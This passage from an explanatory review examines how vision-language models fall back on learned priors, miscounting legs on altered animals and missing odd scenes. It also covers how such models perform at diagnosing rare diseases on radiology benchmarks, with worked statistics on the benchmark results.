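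A model that reads the wrong cell can give the same answer as one that follows the pattern, because a neighbouring cell often holds the number that the pattern suggests. The researchers left the grids out of their check on unaltered pictures, so there is no baseline for how well the models read an ordinary cell. Adding that baseline would help, as would altering a cell by three or four marks instead of one, so that a small error could not be mistaken for following the pattern.

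### Later models and models trained to point

The September 2025 version of *Vision Language Models are Biased* also tested two models released that summer. Grok 4 scored 17.71% and GPT-5 scored 30.72%. Over half of GPT-5's lead over o4-mini came from chess pieces, where it scored 84.72%, but GPT-5 counted the animals' legs correctly only 4.76% of the time. These results are more than a year old and may not hold for the models of late 2026.

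Larger models did not do reliably better. The researchers compared a small and a large version of two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. The bias rate was higher in the larger version of both, rising from 53% to 68% for Qwen and from 59% to 72% for Pixtral. Accuracy fell by about three points for Qwen and rose by one or two for Pixtral. A larger model may store more facts without getting better at counting, though two pairs of models are limited evidence.

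The type of training seems to matter more. Three open models trained to point at objects by giving their coordinates averaged 36.02% on the whole test. The smallest, Moondream-2B, has only two billion parameters but counted 74.36% of the animals' legs correctly. The researchers used a counting function that returned a list of locations and took the length of the list as the answer, so the model could not directly answer with a remembered "four".

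The two Molmo models could answer with or without pointing. They pointed for 39% of the "How many" questions and 63% of the "Count" questions, and their accuracy was 29% and 45% respectively. This supports the idea that the models go wrong partly because they answer without locating each leg. It also means the extra legs are clear enough for a model to find, so poor pictures can't explain the larger models' failure on animals.

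Even with pointing, Moondream-2B got under 2% of the board questions right, and the three models scored between 0 and 14% on the grids. The low grid scores are another reason to suspect that the grid questions are hard to begin with.

### Odd uses of familiar things

An extra leg is only one way a picture can defy expectations. In *Can Vision–Language Models Truly Understand Images?*, Lin, Su and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range with a benchmark called ContraSense. GPT-4.1 wrote descriptions of strange scenes and six multiple-choice questions for each, and an image generator drew the scenes. Five people then corrected or removed cases where the picture, text and answers did not match. They kept 4,698 questions, or 783 pictures at six questions each.

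The scenes break common sense in five ways. An object may be in an unlikely place, such as a boat in a bathroom, or have the wrong attribute, like a black banana. It may be the wrong size, or do something physically impossible, such as float in mid-air. The fifth group covers odd functions and states, such as a banana used as a phone or an ice cube on fire.

Lin and colleagues also ran a blind control, which the VLMBias check lacked. They made a matching set of normal scenes, then replaced the pictures with random noise. Without the pictures, the models still averaged over 95% on the common-sense questions about the normal scenes, but they scored far lower on the corresponding questions about the strange scenes.

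When given the pictures, the best of the eight models, GPT-4.1, scored 60.03% on the strange scenes and 86.08% on the normal ones. People scored 96.04% on the strange scenes. A model gets credit for a picture only if it answers all six questions correctly, so a model that was right on 92% of individual questions, with its errors spread at random, would score about 61%.

However, the errors were probably not spread at random. On a hand-picked set of questions where the correct answer was unexpected, GPT-4.1 got 45% right, compared with the 20% expected from guessing among the five options. GPT-4.1 may have had an advantage over the other models because it wrote the questions.

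GPT-4.1 did worst on odd functions and states, scoring 45% on them and 59 to 62% on the other four groups. Five of the other seven models also did worst on functions and states. DeepSeek-VL and Llama 3.2 did worst on odd sizes, although Lin and colleagues describe functions and states as the hardest group for all eight models. The reported percentages suggest that the functions and states group has only about 110 pictures, so small differences in its scores mean little, but GPT-4.1's gap of 13 points or more is probably real.

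Lin and colleagues suggest that these pictures require knowing what people do with objects as well as noticing how things look. This is plausible, because a black banana differs from an ordinary one in a single visible property, while a banana used as a phone may look completely normal, and only the way someone holds it is strange. They also describe most models' results on this group as close to random, which is too harsh, since someone guessing would get all six questions right for only about one picture in 15,625.

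ContraSense is new, but the eight models it tests are fairly old, all dating from 2025 or earlier. Its scores are also hard to compare with those from VLMBias, because ContraSense questions come with five options, some of which a model can often rule out, while VLMBias questions about the number of legs come with none.

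## Whether models fail to see the oddity or overrule it

When a model says a five-legged dog has four legs, it may have missed the fifth leg, or it may have detected it but still given the usual number. The fix depends on which happened. If the model missed the leg, it needs better vision, but if it detected the leg, a different prompt or some extra training of the language model might be enough.

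VLMBias mixed the two causes because many of its questions were about closely packed lines and stripes. *CounterCount* tries to separate the causes by keeping most counts small. Models make fewer mistakes counting two or three objects than counting ten, so an error on a small count is more likely to come from the prior.

### Pairs of pictures that differ in one count

The dataset has 554 pairs of pictures. For each pair, Google's image generator Nano-Banana drew an ordinary subject, such as a car with four wheels, then changed the number of one part while keeping the viewpoint, lighting and background the same. The researchers checked every pair by hand and regenerated those that failed. The pairs cover 379 subjects, including parrots, cottages and currency signs. Many of the changes are obvious, such as a giraffe with five heads or a Mount Fuji with four peaks.

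Pairing gives each altered picture its own baseline. If a model is right about the ordinary parrot but wrong about the altered one, the lighting and background can't explain the error, because they are the same in both pictures.

Each question in *CounterCount* has four options, including the correct count and the usual one. When the two differ by more than one, a third option lies between them. For a parrot with four legs instead of two, the options are two, three, four and five. A model that misses one leg should choose three, so answering "two" suggests that it recalled the usual number. In VLMBias, both errors led to the same answer. They still do in *CounterCount* when the edit adds a single part.

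People got 98.9% of the ordinary pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones right. These figures come from majority votes of 25 people per picture, which hide individual mistakes. If each person were right only 70% of the time, and independently of the others, the majority would still be right about 98% of the time. Unlike the models, people also had to pass a practice round in which six of the ten pictures were altered, so they knew to expect odd counts.

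### Half right on the altered pictures

The 16 VLMs averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the canonical count for 39.1% of the altered pictures and another wrong number for 11.4%. The canonical count therefore made up 77% of their errors, compared with about 33% if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. The results were nearly the same when the models had to give a number without seeing any options, with 46.8% of answers correct and 39.3% canonical.

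Two of the models were commercial, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 had the highest score on ordinary pictures, 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. The open models Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered pictures. A buyer who chose by the scores on ordinary pictures would therefore have picked a model that was below average on altered ones, another example of showcase bias. The researchers turned reasoning off for this test, so the scores do not measure how well either commercial model does when it reasons first.

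In every open model family except Gemma-3, larger models did better on altered pictures. In Gemma-3, accuracy fell with size. These results are more encouraging than those in VLMBias, where larger models in two older families were not reliably better.

Models overlooked removed parts far more often than added ones. They gave the canonical count, such as four legs for a three-legged cat, for 64 to 67% of pictures with a part removed and 22 to 36% of those with a part added. A model can detect an extra tail directly, but where a leg is missing there is only background, so the model has to count the remaining legs to notice the change.

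Accuracy also ranged from 20% on insects and other crawling creatures to 82% on housing. This may be partly because larger numbers are harder to count, and insects have more legs than a cottage has chimneys. The prior is presumably also weaker for cottages, because real ones vary in how many chimneys they have.

### Attempts to change the answer

The researchers next changed the question, the picture and the model's internal calculations one at a time. The table shows the average effect of each change on altered pictures, in percentage points.

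| Change | Models tested | Accuracy | Canonical answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| General word instead of the subject's name | 16 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Blurring everything except the counted parts | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Warning that pictures may be altered | 16 | +4.3 | −4.8 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 4 | +3.8 | −3.2 |
| More attention to the counted parts | 14 | +3.3 | −4.0 |

Asking about "this animal" instead of "this parrot" made almost no difference, so the model must be identifying the subject from the picture, rather than from the word in the question, when it gives the usual number.

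Blurring everything except the legs was meant to make the subject harder to recognise while keeping the legs countable. If recognising a parrot leads the model to answer "two", blurring should make that answer less common, and it did slightly. But keeping only the legs in focus also directs the model to them, and a sharp picture of a bird's leg can still suggest a bird.

Warning models that counts might be unrealistic and telling them, "Count only what you actually see," raised their average to 53.8%. People's average went from 97.5% to 97.8%. People had already practised on altered pictures, so the warned models are the fairer comparison, and they still scored 44 points lower.

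In the reasoning test, four models could write up to 16,384 tokens before answering. The 3.8-point gain comes from a single run that sampled tokens at random, whereas the ordinary test always took the most probable token. Some of the gain may therefore not come from reasoning.

Attention is the calculation that sets how much each image patch and each word contributes to the model's next step. A model runs many of these calculations in parallel, in units called attention heads. Each head scores every patch and word, and a function called softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%.

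In two models whose attention the researchers measured, the counted parts received more of it when the answer was right, by 35% in Qwen3-VL-8B and 20% in Gemma-3-4B. That could mean that attention leads to correct answers. It could also mean that some legs are simply easier both to pick out and to count. To find out, the researchers changed the scores directly in selected heads:

new score = old score + ln α, for patches showing the counted parts

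new score = old score + ln β, for the rest of the image

Adding ln α to a patch's score multiplies its weight by α before softmax normalizes the weights to sum to 1. If the legs have 10% of a head's attention, tripling their weight (α = 3) and leaving the other patches' weights unchanged (β = 1) raises the legs' share to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.9) = 25%. Setting β to zero removes the rest of the image from that head's attention.

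Gains ranged from 0.9 points for Gemma-4-31B to 5.8 for Qwen3-VL-8B. The researchers tried 12 settings on each model and reported the best, so these figures probably overstate what any one setting would achieve on new pictures. The method also needs a person to mark the counted parts in advance, so it is useful for diagnosis but not as a remedy.

### What small gains can prove

If an error goes away after just a warning, missing information didn't cause it, because the warning doesn't include the number of legs. The same is true of errors that go away with reasoning, apart from the doubt about random sampling. Both effects are good evidence that models sometimes have the information they need to count correctly but give the usual number anyway.

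Blurring and extra attention are weaker evidence because both rely on a person having marked where the legs are, and finding the legs is part of counting them. A model that improves with this help may have been bad at finding legs, which is a failure of perception.

Most of the errors also remain. Even if all four gains added up in full, the average would reach only about 65%, and the gains probably include many of the same answers. *CounterCount* concludes that models rely on prior knowledge "rather than failing to encode" the visual evidence. The experiments support this for a few pictures in every hundred. For the remaining errors, the models may not have encoded the evidence, or the prior may be too strong for a one-sentence warning to overcome.

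### Why blue strawberries are easier

The results for recoloured objects in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* seem to point the other way. The paper tested five small models, with 3 to 10 billion parameters, on pictures such as a blue strawberry. Asked what colour the strawberry in the picture was, the models gave the visible colour at least 86% of the time. Asked what colour a strawberry *usually* is, they gave the right answer only 18 to 56% of the time, and in most of the errors they followed the picture rather than what they had learned.

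To find which parts of the model were responsible, the researchers ran it twice on the same blue strawberry, once with each question. They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the first run into the second and checked whether the answer changed. Only 2.5 to 4.8% of heads had a strong effect, and most of these were in the second half of the network. Switching off the main group changed 68 to 96% of answers about the usual colour but only 0.8 to 7.5% of answers about the visible colour. The models therefore need these heads to answer from memory, but not to report the colour in the picture.

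This experiment left out the errors that matter most here, because the researchers analysed only pictures for which a model had answered both questions correctly (73 to 212 of the 467, depending on the model). If a model had called the blue strawberry red when asked about the picture, they discarded the case. The heads they found are involved when someone asks for stored knowledge, but may or may not be involved when a model gives the usual answer by mistake.

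A second check also suggests that reporting the visible colour is less automatic. The researchers kept the question the same, compared the original picture with the recoloured one, and switched off the heads this comparison identified. Up to 41% of answers about the visible colour then changed in one model, but under 2% changed in another.

Colour and counting may differ only in how much evidence a picture provides. Blue covers most of the strawberry, so dozens of patches show it. A fifth leg takes up only a few patches, and the model has to distinguish it from the other four. By Bayes' rule, strong evidence can outweigh a prior that weak evidence cannot, so the same model could report the unusual colour correctly but still give the usual number of legs.

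If that is right, a single model should do much better on altered colours than on altered leg counts. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested both in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. Qwen3-VL 32B named the colour of recoloured animals correctly 70% of the time and counted altered legs correctly 4.2% of the time. This gap could also arise because the prior is stronger for legs, since real animals vary more in colour than in number of legs. Switching off the heads from the strawberry experiment while a model counts legs would show whether the two kinds of conflict share a mechanism. The researchers found mostly the same heads on a set of 42 odd scenes, such as a snowplough clearing sand, but the set did not include counting.

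### Correct answers among repeated tries

If a model has the visual evidence but usually overrules it, some of its less probable answers should be right. To look for such answers, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes*, asked three models each question eight times. The multiple-choice questions came from CDH-Bench, a set of pictures with odd counts, relations or attributes. For a picture of a chair floating in mid-air, about seven in eight answers put the chair on the floor, and some described its legs as resting on the rug.

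Two measures summarise the eight answers. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers, drawn at random from the eight, is correct. Prior-lock@k is the chance that all k are the canonical answer. For a question with c correct answers and p canonical ones,

pass@k = 1 − C(8 − c, k) / C(8, k)

prior-lock@k = C(p, k) / C(8, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The published figures are averages over all questions. With one correct answer and seven canonical ones, as for the chair, pass@1 is 12.5% and prior-lock@1 is 87.5%. For four answers, both are 35 out of 70, or 50%. For all eight, pass@8 is 100% and prior-lock@8 is zero.

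Allowing eight answers instead of one raised pass@k by 15 to 22 points in the three models and lowered prior-lock@k by 14 to 18 points. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models had detected the oddity and that perception was not the limiting factor.

But repeated guessing also raises pass@k. A model that picks at random from four options has a 25% chance of being right on one try and a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight. Random guessing on about a quarter to a third of the questions would produce the whole increase in pass@k, but it would lower prior-lock@k by only 6 to 8 points, so it does not explain both results. Choosing at random between the canonical answer and the right one on about a third of the questions would explain both. The model might choose this way because it had picked up something from the picture, or because the other two options were implausible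 even without it. Running the questions without pictures would help show which explanation is right.

Repeated sampling does not help much either. Someone still has to pick out the correct answer, and a majority vote on the chair would give the wrong one, that it is on the floor.

Ling and colleagues' training experiment is more convincing. They asked Qwen3-VL-8B about common facts without pictures to find out which answers it gave at least 80% of the time. They replaced these answers with rarer ones, such as a strawberry with pink flesh, and wrote scene descriptions and questions to match. They then trained the language part of the model to prefer reasoning that followed the description over reasoning that reverted to the common fact. They used no pictures in the training and left the visual part of the model unchanged.

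After training, average accuracy on three sets of odd pictures rose from 66.8% to 80.4%, and the share of canonical answers fell from 31.5% to 18.2%. Accuracy on normal pictures changed by at most 0.3 points, whereas it would have fallen if the model had only learned to choose the strange option. The visual part of the model was kept fixed, so it must already have been passing on useful information that the language model had not been using. Some of the training text came from a much larger model, so generally better reasoning may explain part of the gain. The trained model still got about a third of the multiple-choice questions from CDH-Bench wrong.

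### Worked examples in the prompt

Wang and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt, each consisting of a picture, a question and the right answer. This doesn't change the model, so an improvement suggests that it already had the ability. VLMBias had tried this with a couple of examples, but the model could copy the answer "five" from the example. Wang and colleagues used up to 32 examples and balanced the answers, so that leg counts from one to five appeared about equally often.

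The test covers leg counts, animal colours, the shapes of road signs, the direction an object faces and the position of one object relative to another. With 16 examples, accuracy on altered pictures rose by 27.2 points for Qwen3-VL 235B and by 15.1 for the 32B version. On ordinary pictures, it rose by 2.9 points for the 235B version and fell by 1.6 for the 32B. If the examples had only taught the models how to format an answer, accuracy should have risen on both kinds of picture.

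Leg counting improved a great deal. On altered animals, Gemma-4 31B's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 70.1%, and Qwen3-VL 32B's from 4.2% to 35.8%. But 35.8% is only modestly better than the roughly 25% a model would get if it stopped giving the usual number and guessed among the other four answers.

Changing what the examples contained helps rule out such guessing. The table shows Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs, with ordinary and altered animals combined.

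| Content of the 16 examples | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No examples | 32.1 |
| Animals with their leg counts | 54.4 |
| Plain shapes with their number | 43.5 |
| Animals with their colours | 34.6 |
| Blank images with leg counts | 28.4 |

The blank images were paired with the same spread of answers as the real examples, so the spread alone doesn't explain the gain. Plain shapes produced about half the gain, even though they included no odd animals. Examples of counting seem to make the model count instead of naming the animal and recalling a number.

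Wang and colleagues found further support for this by matching image patches to approximate words and blocking the patches that matched the animal's name, such as "peacock". Qwen3-VL 32B's accuracy at counting legs rose from 32.1% to 46.3% without any worked examples, while blocking the same number of random patches lowered it to 28.2%. The gain is much larger than the one *CounterCount* got from blurring, perhaps because a blurred peacock is still recognisable. Words can also strengthen the prior, though they aren't needed to trigger it. Putting a sentence such as "Dogs typically have 4 legs" before the question reduced accuracy from 33.0% to 28.9%.

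Seven of the ten models in the comparison between families had leg scores of exactly 30.0% without examples, which is 60 of the 200 pictures. Giving the usual number every time should have produced 90 correct answers, because 90 of the pictures were supposed to show ordinary animals, so this alone doesn't explain the shared score. Some of the labels may be wrong, or the models may agree on a wrong number for certain species. Either way, the 32.1% in the table understates how well recall works on ordinary animals.

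Worked examples also have drawbacks. Sixteen or more pictures can make a prompt very long, which may be why some smaller models got worse. The user also has to know the question in advance and have labelled pictures ready. With examples, Qwen3-VL 32B lost 7 points on questions about the legs of ordinary animals and gained about 32 on altered ones. At those rates, the examples improve its overall accuracy only if more than about 18% of the animals are unusual.

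Turning on reasoning did not consistently help the larger models, with or without worked examples, although a limit of 1,024 tokens may have cut some of the reasoning short.

### Pictures that generators could not draw

Image generators have a similar problem producing unusual images. Wang and colleagues used Google's Gemini to make the altered pictures, and two people independently checked each one without knowing what it was supposed to show. A picture passed only if both gave the intended answer and found the quality good enough.

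| Altered property | Pictures made | Pictures accepted | Share accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape of a road sign | 133 | 120 | 90.2 |
| Colour of an animal | 135 | 120 | 88.9 |
| Direction an object faces | 158 | 80 | 50.6 |
| Position of two objects | 208 | 80 | 38.5 |
| Number of legs | 302 | 110 | 36.4 |
| All | 936 | 510 | 54.5 |

Gemini easily generated unusual colours and shapes, but nearly two thirds of its leg edits failed. Some were rejected for blur, hidden legs or visible editing marks, so the 192 rejected pictures may not all show animals with the usual number of legs. Still, leg counts were the hardest property both for Gemini to draw and for Qwen3-VL 32B to read. A strong prior could cause both problems, but so could a general difficulty with keeping track of separate, similar parts.

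The checking also removed any picture on which the two checkers disagreed, so the remaining ones are easy for people by design. This is reasonable for a study of unusual instances, but near-perfect human scores on such sets are weak evidence of how well people would do on unfiltered odd pictures.

### Errors that are failures of perception

Models also miscount things that have no usual number, so overruled evidence can't explain every error. Wang and colleagues made 450 pictures of 8 to 16 plain shapes. Giving models examples improved accuracy by varying amounts for different numbers of shapes, and lowered it at 10 and 15. If examples could make a model count reliably, they should have helped at every number. Examples also helped less with altered animals that had four or five legs than with those that had fewer.

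In *CounterCount*, accuracy on altered pictures similarly fell from 69% when the correct count was two to 20% when it was seven or more. Accuracy on ordinary pictures showed no such trend, presumably because recalling that a spider has eight legs is no harder than recalling that a bird has two. A steep drop with larger numbers is what poor counting would produce, though the prior may also be stronger for some of the subjects with many parts. Models also got only 66% of the ordinary currency signs right, even though the usual number was correct.

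Some models miscount even small numbers of plain objects. Wang and colleagues asked models to count between one and eight circles among other shapes. Qwen3-VL 32B was right 93.8% of the time without examples, so its 4.2% on altered legs can't come from a general inability to count to five. Gemma-4 31B scored only 54.4% on the circles, although it did much better on the legs. Examples raised its circle score to 83.8%, which suggests that it had partly misunderstood the task.

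For legs, the worked examples give a rough estimate of how many errors were correctable. They removed about 62% of Gemma-4 31B's errors on altered animals and 33% of Qwen3-VL 32B's. Lucky guesses may account for much of Qwen's reduction. The remaining errors could come from weak vision or from a prior that 16 examples were not enough to overcome.

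## Rare diagnoses in medical scans

Only specialists can recognise a rare disease on a scan. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans, learn to identify diseases they may see only a few times in a career. A model that always answers with a common disease will usually be right, just as it would usually be right to answer "four" when asked how many legs a dog has, but the patients it misdiagnoses may go without treatment.

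In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*, Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) surveyed ten radiologists and trainees and found widespread use of general-purpose chatbots for discussing difficult scans. They then tested five leading VLMs on 50 scans chosen to be hard.

### Fifty hard scans

Radiologists and trainees from several institutions sent in cases, and two experienced radiologists selected 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 ordinary X-rays. They chose only cases of a kind they had both seen in the previous five years, and only if the image alone was enough for a single clear diagnosis. A reverse image search found no copies in public datasets, so the models had probably not trained on these scans.

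Each model was prompted to give the single most specific diagnosis, without an explanation or any statement of uncertainty. An exact match earned one point and a partly correct diagnosis half a point. Each model was run on the 50 cases three times in August 2025. Four qualified radiologists and four trainees read the same cases.

| Reader | Average score (%) | Published 95% interval (%) |
|---|---|---|
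| Radiologists | 83 | 75–90 |
| Trainees | 45 | 39–52 |
| GPT-5 | 30 | 20–42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 19–39 |
| o3 | 23 | 14–33 |
| Grok 4 | 12 | 6–19 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1 | 0–3 |

The intervals are wide because 50 cases is a small sample. If a model has a probability p of being right on each of n cases, the standard error of its score is √(p(1 − p)/n). A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. For GPT-5, with p = 0.3, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7/50), or about 6.5 percentage points, which gives an interval of roughly 17% to 43%. The published interval is slightly narrower, partly because half points make the scores less variable.

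Running each model three times on the same 50 cases shows how much its answers vary, but not how well it would do on other cases, so the sample is still 50 cases, not 150. Similarly, the trainees' interval looks too narrow because it is about as wide as we would expect from 200 unrelated readings, but the four trainees all read the same 50 scans.

The test can't show whether GPT-5 is better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored one point lower, but the gap between GPT-5 and the radiologists is far too large to be due to chance.

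### Hard cases and everyday work

A confidence interval accounts only for chance in which 50 hard cases were included in the test, not for how those cases differ from a hospital's ordinary patients, many of whom have normal scans or common diseases. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose cases that separate experts from beginners, so GPT-5's 30% score probably understates its everyday accuracy. They mention another evaluation in which OpenAI's o1, an older model, scored 59% on exam-style radiology cases, about the same as expert radiologists.

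Models can still perform poorly on common conditions. Felesteen's *هل يمكن الوثوق بـ"تشات جي بي تي" في قراءة الأشعة* describes an October 2026 study in *Emergency Radiology* in which researchers asked GPT-5 whether wrist X-rays showed a fracture. Broken wrists are among the most common injuries, but GPT-5 missed 83 of 170. It also reported fractures in 59 of 200 X-rays that had none. Its accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 54.1% for answering "no" every time.

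The researchers left out 26 other images because GPT-5 gave no clear answer. Counting those as wrong would lower its accuracy to 57.6%. GPT-5 was given no patient history and only one prompt. It is also over a year old, so newer models may do better. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model that fails on hard scans is good at easy ones.

### Common diseases in place of rare ones

GPT-5's written reasoning gives some idea of why it failed. Datta and colleagues showed it several chest images of rare conditions, including scimitar syndrome, in which a vein from the lung drains into the wrong place. GPT-5 mostly diagnosed common acute illnesses, such as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung. The researchers suggest that public datasets contain many more examples of these illnesses than of the rare conditions, which fits the explanation that models give the likely answer.

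In a few cases, GPT-5 seems to have identified the right evidence but then given a diagnosis that didn't fit it. In one case, it briefly identified signs of a malformed thigh bone, but returned to its first diagnosis, a more common hip problem. In another, it listed signs of over-inflated lungs on a chest X-ray, but concluded that the X-ray was normal.

Other errors look like failures of perception. One scan showed a swelling where the tube from the left kidney enters the bladder. GPT-5 missed it, reported cysts in both normal-looking kidneys, and diagnosed an inherited kidney disease. Knowing more about how common each disease is would not have helped it see the swelling.

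Datta and colleagues say that failures to detect visible problems are common, but they give examples of each kind of error rather than counts. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the calculation that produced its answer. Both kinds of error probably occur, but the examples don't show which is more common.

More reasoning made little difference. In a separate run, GPT-5 scored 25% at its lowest reasoning setting and 26% at its highest, although the highest took about 66 seconds per case instead of 10.

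### Gemini 3.0 Pro and the trainees

Google released Gemini 3.0 Pro in November 2025, two months after the first results. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) gave it the same 50 cases and the same prompt in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs with a high reasoning setting (59%, 52% and 60%).

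This is a large improvement on GPT-5, and chance probably doesn't explain all of it. The evidence for the claim in the title is weaker, because the score of 51% is only three points out of 50 above the trainees' 45%, and its confidence interval runs from about 37% to 65%.

The trainees' overall score of 45% also conflicts with their scores by scan type in the original paper, which were 57% on CT scans, 58% on MRI scans and 53% on X-rays. An overall average can't be lower than all three of its parts. Weighting the three scores by the number of cases gives an average of about 56%. If that is correct, Gemini 3.0 Pro scored below the trainees in the web test and about the same as them in the other runs.

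One of its clearest gains was on a patient with acute appendicitis, a common emergency. GPT-5 had considered Crohn's disease and settled on intussusception, where one part of the bowel slides into another. Intussusception is much less common than appendicitis, so GPT-5 had chosen a rarer condition over the likely one. The case also shows that some of the test's hard cases are common diseases that are difficult to see. A RadLE score therefore reflects both rarity and other kinds of difficulty, and the published results do not separate the two.

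### Points for saying "I don't know"

The first version of the test required a diagnosis for every scan. RadLE 2.0, which the group released in 2026, lets a model answer "I don't know" instead. If the model does give a diagnosis, it rates its confidence from 0 to 4. The new version has 200 cases and compares 16 models with a panel of radiologists, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

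A correct answer with high confidence earns full points, a wrong answer with high confidence loses the same number of points, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum total is 2,000 points, so each case is presumably worth up to 10.

Suppose model A answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 120 right. It scores

(120 × 10) − (80 × 10) = 400.

Model B would have given the same answers, but it says "I don't know" on 60 cases, of which it would have got 10 right and 50 wrong. It now has 110 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and scores

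(110 × 10) − (30 × 10) = 800.

Model B makes fewer correct diagnoses but doubles its score, because it avoids 50 confident mistakes.

If a model has a probability p of being right, answering with full confidence scores 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average. This is above zero only when p is over 50%, so a model that is always fully confident but right less than half the time would score worse than one that never answered. A hospital might want a higher threshold. If a wrong diagnosis did three times as much harm as a right one did good, a model should answer only when it was more than 75% sure.

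The Decoder does not give the points for the middle confidence levels, which affect whether the rule rewards honest ratings. Suppose a medium-confidence answer gains or loses 5 points. A model that is 60% sure would then average 2 points by claiming full confidence and 1 point by claiming medium confidence, so it would do better to exaggerate. To reward honest ratings, the rule would need to add more points for a right medium-confidence answer than it subtracts for a wrong one, such as 7 and 3. The same model would then average 3 points by claiming medium confidence, more than the 2 it would get by exaggerating. The group has announced a full scientific paper, which should explain how the levels work.

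### Different winners on different measures

The radiologists scored 988.7 points, about 49% of the maximum, and the best model scored 758. The percentage of cases answered correctly can be higher than the percentage of points earned. For example, someone who answered every case with full confidence and was right 75% of the time would score 1,000, about half the maximum.

With 200 cases, chance could move a model's total by about 200 to 250 points either way if most of its answers were confident. The radiologists' lead of 231 points is about the same size. Comparing their answers with the model's case by case would measure the gap more precisely, because both read the same easy and hard scans.

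Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the best total among the models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed the most cases correctly, nearly as many as the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on a third measure, whether a model refers the right cases to a radiologist. This measure also accounts for how many cases the model handles on its own, because a model could avoid every mistake by referring them all.

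According to The Decoder, several models would have scored much better if they had abstained more often. This was especially clear for models with freely available parameters and those trained for medicine, which attempted nearly every case. Wrong answers are easy to remove once the correct diagnosis is known, but in use the model has to identify them itself, and several of the leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence.

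Even accurate confidence ratings may not protect patients with rare diseases. A disease that affects 1 patient in 10,000 has a probability of only about 2% even when it is 200 times as likely as a common disease to produce the findings on the scan. A model that reports its confidence correctly will give the common disease a probability of 98%, which is too high for it to abstain. It will be right for about 98% of patients with such scans, but wrong for every one who has the rare disease. To find those patients, someone has to decide that a 2% chance of the disease justifies a further test.

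### When models do better on rare diseases

Unlike RadLE, *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports separate scores for rare and common diseases. Under some test conditions, models did better on the rare ones. The benchmark, RadM-Bench, has 720 cases. Half are English teaching cases from Eurorad, a public collection run by the European Society of Radiology. The other half are unpublished routine cases from one Chinese hospital.

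Ten VLMs received a short written history of each patient, either alone or with images that a radiologist had selected. They listed five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Two radiologists, who did not know which model had written each list, gave every diagnosis 0 to 3 points for how complete it was. A first-place diagnosis kept all its points, a second-place one kept 80%, and so on down to 20% for the fifth. Each list's score was that of its highest-scoring diagnosis. For example, a complete diagnosis in third place earned 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 points, more than the 1 point for a vague but correct diagnosis in first place.

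Every model averaged below 1.5 out of 3 on both halves. The table shows how many models averaged higher on rare diseases than on common ones, and the scores of two of them.

| Cases | Information given | Models better on rare diseases | o3, rare / common | Gemini 2.5 Flash, rare / common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | History only | 9 of 10 | 0.60 / 0.37 | 0.62 / 0.43 |
| Teaching | History and images | 10 of 10 | 1.26 / 1.04 | 1.04 / 0.84 |
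| Hospital | History only | 3 of 10 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.32 / 0.56 |
| Hospital | History and images | 5 of 10 | 1.15 / 0.76 | 1.20 / 0.76 |

Without images, most models did better on rare diseases than on other diseases in the teaching cases and worse on them in the hospital cases, but that comparison doesn't test image recognition. With images, five of the ten models did better on rare diseases in the hospital cases too, including all four commercial models in the test. Their scores were 0.26 to 0.44 points higher on rare diseases, and for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash this gap was larger than in the teaching cases.

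The hospital figures come from 31 rare cases, compared with 164 in the teaching half. For o3 with images, the published 95% interval on all 360 hospital cases is 0.69 to 0.90, or about 0.1 either way. With 31 cases and similarly varied scores, the interval would be √(360/31), or about 3.4 times, as wide. That puts o3's score on rare diseases between about 0.8 and 1.5, so it could be much better than its score on common diseases or almost no better. The differences between rare and common diseases without images are smaller, and chance could explain any one of them.

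The seven-of-ten result is much weaker evidence than seven results from separate sets of patients would be, because all ten models were tested on the same 31 patients. If a few of those patients happened to have very misleading histories, all ten models would probably do worse on the rare group.

### Were the teaching cases memorised?

Eurorad's cases have been online for years, the oldest since 1999, and the models may well have trained on some of them. A model could then match a patient's history to a page in its training data instead of working out the diagnosis. This would be close to label memorisation, and the test results would overstate how well the models diagnose new patients.

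The commercial models' lower scores on the hospital cases are consistent with memorisation. With images, o3 averaged 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the hospital cases. But memorisation alone would not explain why the models did better on rare diseases than on common ones among the teaching cases, since both come from the same website. It might if rare cases were easier to remember. A very unusual disease may have only a handful of pages about it, including the one in the test, while a case of pneumonia is one of thousands.

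Wu and colleagues did not test for memorisation, and they list several other possible causes. Teachers tend to pick textbook examples, in which a rare disease shows its typical signs. Routine patients often have several illnesses at once, or signs that are barely visible. The two halves also cover different sets of diseases, because one takes its definition of "rare" from an American patient organisation and the other from a Chinese government list. Teaching cases typically have six images, compared with two for hospital cases.

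Textbook examples alone could produce the lead on rare diseases in the teaching cases, without any memorisation.

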